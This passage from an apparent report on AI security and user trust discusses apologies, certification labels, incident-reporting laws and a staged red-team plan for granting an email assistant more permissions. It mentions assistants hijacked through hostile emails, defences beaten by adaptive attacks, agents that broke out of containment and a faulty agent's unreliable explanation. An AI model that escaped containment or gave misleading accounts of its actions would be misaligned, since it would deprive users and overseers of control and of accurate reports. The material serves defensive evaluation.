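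The adviser at fault was human, so the result applies to AI agents only by analogy. Suppose a monitoring program blocks a forged payment that an email assistant was about to make. The user learns that the safeguards work and that a stranger fooled the assistant. If people react as they did to the adviser, they will blame the assistant and give the monitor no credit. It would be accurate to trust the assistant less on its own. But the user relies on the assistant and the monitor together, and the payment was blocked, so turning them off could be a mistake.

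Companies more often respond with words. *When Robots Say No* (2025), a paper on robots that explain their refusals, cites a review that found mixed results for apologies, denials, promises and explanations. The paper also describes an experiment with repeated failures in which none of the four restored trust to its original level, although the robot may have failed again before people had time to regain trust. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), a paper on household robots, reports that apologies and explanations become less effective as failures accumulate. Denial sometimes did worse than saying nothing, and a broken promise reduced trust more than a failure that followed a simpler response.

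That last finding suggests that a company may be unable to keep a promise that an attack can't happen again. It can more safely promise to close the route the attacker used and publish the results of further tests.

The research also conflicts on who should take the blame. In some experiments, apologies worked better when the robot accepted responsibility, but in one navigation task the most effective explanation blamed outside circumstances. The second result is a concern for security because a provider can truthfully blame criminals after any attack, and this may restore trust very well while the flaw is still there. The most effective explanation doesn't necessarily give users an accurate view.

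Chatbots can apologise too, and *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) found that users broadly preferred apologies that explained the mistake. But the experiment measured which apology people liked, and did not compare apologising with not apologising. Explanations from a hijacked or faulty agent are also unreliable, as the Replit case showed. In experiments on cooperation between AI agents, *From Apology to Action* (2026) found that an apology was limited evidence of what an agent would do next. It recommends judging repair by later behaviour.

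Testing a security fix means attacking the repaired system again, with attackers who know what changed. OpenAI's fix to its package store in July didn't keep its agents contained for long, so anyone who regained trust because of it would soon have been wrong. A failed attempt to repeat the attack is much better evidence that a fix works than an announcement is, though it is harder to explain to users.

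### What certificates do to trust

Most users can't run such tests, so governments and companies have proposed that auditors run them and summarise the results in a label. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) found that a label from an unbiased third party was the most popular idea in its interviews about AI labels. One interviewee wanted something centralised so that companies couldn't invent their own labels.

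Several experiments suggest that labels raise trust. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) found that labels increased trust and willingness to use AI among 302 people, and eased worries about privacy more than worries about performance. Three later experiments in *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) had similar results, and the effect was stronger when the label listed the principles that the system met. People also trusted unlabelled systems less after seeing a labelled one. The first of these three experiments used a convenience sample of 128 people recruited through social media, after the researchers excluded 38 others who failed an attention check, so its results needed support from the other two.

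A larger experiment found almost no effect. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and to decide how much of it a financial adviser should invest. Each participant had one of four advisers: a human, an AI system with no stated checks, an AI system with a certificate from TÜV (an agency that Germans know from car inspections), or an AI system with a mathematical proof that it worked correctly. After deciding, participants learned that the investments had either gained 10% or lost 3% a year over five years.

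| | No stated checks | Certified | Mathematically proven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 |
| Average investment | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 |
| Median investment | €50,000 | €50,000 | €65,000 |
| Feeling of knowing how the adviser works (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 |

Neither trust nor the amount invested differed significantly. The median investment was higher with the proven adviser, which Tausch and colleagues treat as meaningful, but many people chose round sums such as €50,000 or €80,000, so a few people could shift the median a lot. The only clear effect was that people with the proven adviser felt they understood it better, although they had learned very little about how it worked.

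The gain or loss had a far larger effect. Trust was 1.25 standard deviations higher after a gain than after a loss, even though the explanation included market conditions as a cause. In security, a good outcome is even weaker evidence, because a year without a known attack may mean only that nobody attacked or nobody noticed an attack.

One possible reason for the conflicting results is that labels help only below a certain level of trust. Tausch and colleagues cite research on website seals that found such a threshold. Other possible reasons are that the money was imaginary and that most people are unfamiliar with proofs of this kind.

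A label that reliably raises trust improves calibration only if it is hard to get for insecure products. Suppose half of all assistants are secure, and an auditor approves 90% of the secure ones and 30% of the others. Then 75% of labelled assistants are secure, compared with 12.5% of unlabelled ones, so users are right to trust the labelled ones more. If the auditor approves 90% of both kinds, half of the labelled assistants are insecure, the same share as among all assistants. The experiments on labels would have had the same results in either case, because participants saw the label but not the auditing.

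An auditor who used only standard attacks could easily approve an insecure defence, such as the filter MELON, which only adaptive attacks beat. Software can also change after an audit, as postmark-mcp did. A useful certificate would therefore list the attacks tried, the number of attempts allowed, the version tested and the expiry date.

People may also assume a label covers more than it does. Tausch and colleagues describe an older study of online shops in which a seal for business and security practices raised shoppers' expectations of the products. Similarly, a fairness certificate could make users think an assistant can resist hostile emails.

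### Duties to report incidents

Incident reports could correct trust that is too high. Several laws now require them, or soon will:

| Law | Who has to report | Time limit | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the most advanced models | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | The model's provider | Without undue delay | August 2025 |
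| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | Normally 15 days | High-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

The time limits for the two American laws come from Help Net Security, and the date for New York comes from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The EU's high-risk dates reflect a July 2026 amending law that postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Some companies that use AI face shorter deadlines under general EU cybersecurity law. According to Help Net Security, financial firms have four hours to report a major incident under the DORA regulation, and the NIS2 directive, which covers essential services such as energy, requires an early warning within 24 hours.

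Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity, including measures against data poisoning and against inputs designed to make a model fail. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. An ordinary email assistant would usually fall outside this category, even if it could transfer money out of a user's bank account.

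There seems to be no study of whether any of these duties changes users' trust, but there are reasons to expect a weak effect. The reports go to authorities. California's, for example, go to the Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public-records requests, so users will mostly see anonymised summaries. The laws for the most advanced models also focus on catastrophic risks, which may not include a theft from one firm's inboxes.

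A developer also can't report what it hasn't noticed, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were slow to notice their models' break-ins. A company that searches thoroughly will have more incidents to disclose than one that doesn't look, so users who simply count disclosures would trust the careless company more, and companies would have less reason to search. Reports would be a better guide to security if they also described how the company searched and how much it examined.

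### Whether users can judge security at all

One could object that calibrating users' trust is hopeless. Specialists published a dozen defences that failed against determined attackers, so an office worker can hardly be expected to estimate how often an assistant will resist such attackers. De Almeida and colleagues point out that many users can't assess an AI system's trustworthiness or understand an audit of it. Airline passengers rely on regulators instead of inspecting the engines themselves. On this view, AI users should also rely on regulators, and researchers should stop trying to educate them.

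The objection is right that ordinary users can't find out whether an assistant resists 98% or 99.9% of hostile emails, and a slider or a questionnaire won't tell them. But if they rely on institutions instead, they need to know which institutions deserve their trust. Aviation regulators earned trust through decades of published accident investigations, and AI auditing has no comparable record yet.

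Users also know things that an auditor doesn't, such as how much money is in the account, whether the inbox contains medical records, and which tools they have connected to the assistant. An auditor can test the assistant as the company ships it, but not with every combination of tools that customers connect, and one more connection may be enough to make theft possible.

The user's decision is also easier than the auditor's. David C's test is to consider what an attacker could do with direct control of the system's tools, and most people can work that out for their own inbox and bank account. They can decide that a hijacking would do too much harm without knowing how likely one is. So it makes sense for institutions to measure how often attacks succeed and for users to decide how much to risk, provided the product lists its permissions in plain language and lets people change them.

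The objection is still strong for consumers who will never open the settings. They depend on safe defaults and on whether the provider or the bank has to refund a loss. A refund rule would protect people whose trust doesn't match the system's actual security, and would give whoever pays a reason to measure the risk properly.

### An illustration: widening an email assistant's permissions

An organisation can do more than a single user because it can run its own tests and compare the results with what its staff think and do. The following plan illustrates this for a firm of 200 people, using made-up thresholds. It assumes that the firm knows which AI tools its staff use, though many firms don't. According to IBM figures cited by Help Net Security, only 37% of organisations have a policy for detecting unapproved AI tools.

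The firm adds permissions in order of how much harm they could do and how hard that harm would be to undo:

| Stage | What the assistant may do | What the firm's attackers try to achieve | What the firm asks staff | What the firm observes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summarise mail, with links and images switched off | A summary that hides or falsifies something important | Would you act on a summary without opening the email? | How often staff open the email behind a planted false summary |
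| 2 | Draft replies that the user sends | A draft that contains private data or a false claim | Would you send a draft after a quick look? | How many planted errors staff send, and how many good drafts they rewrite |
| 3 | Send replies to existing contacts without asking | A message that leaks data or spreads the attack | Would you let it reply to a customer while you're away? | Which contacts staff exclude, and how often they read sent mail |
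| 4 | Pay existing payees, without changing their bank details | A false or duplicate payment | Would you let it pay a known supplier unchecked? | What limits staff set, and how many planted false payments they catch |

At each stage, the firm tests security before granting the permission. The attackers know which defences the firm uses and get up to 200 tries at each scenario, and the firm counts a scenario as lost if any try works. From stage 3 onwards, the firm stops if the attackers get private data out even once, because a leak can't be undone. The test also needs enough scenarios for a clean result to be meaningful. If 1% of scenarios were vulnerable, a test of 40 would find none about two times in three. Ruling out a share of 1% or more with 95% confidence takes roughly 300 scenarios without a loss, and the result applies only to attacks like the ones the firm tried.

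The firm then compares the answers with the tests. Suppose 80% of staff would let the assistant pay a supplier unchecked, but attackers succeeded in 4 of 40 payment scenarios. Staff then trust the assistant far more than its security justifies, and the firm should stop, fix the weakness and tell them what happened. If only 20% would allow it after 300 scenarios without a loss, there is no safety reason to stop. The firm could publish the results internally and let the willing 20% go first, without pressing the others, who may know of risks in their own work that the tests missed.

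How staff handle drafts can be a reason to stop the rollout even when the other measurements look good. Suppose the firm tells staff to expect occasional tests, then plants 40 faulty drafts at stage 2. If staff send 10 of them, they are catching only three in four, and the firm shouldn't rely on their review as a safeguard at stage 3. If they also rewrite half of the good drafts, the assistant is saving little time, and giving it more permissions won't fix that.

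Before stage 4, the firm also has to consider an attack that works on everybody's assistant on the same day. With a limit of £200 a day per person, 200 assistants could pay out £80,000 in two days before anyone noticed. A combined limit of £2,000 a day for the whole firm would reduce that to £4,000.

Whenever the assistant gets a new model, connected tool or memory feature, the firm tests it again, and the assistant keeps only the previous stage's permissions until it passes. Staff won't make this adjustment themselves, because the assistant will look the same to them after an update. The firm may also decide that some permissions are never worth granting. For example, letting the assistant pay new payees without approval might save a few clicks a week, but a single new attack technique could make every earlier test result out of date.
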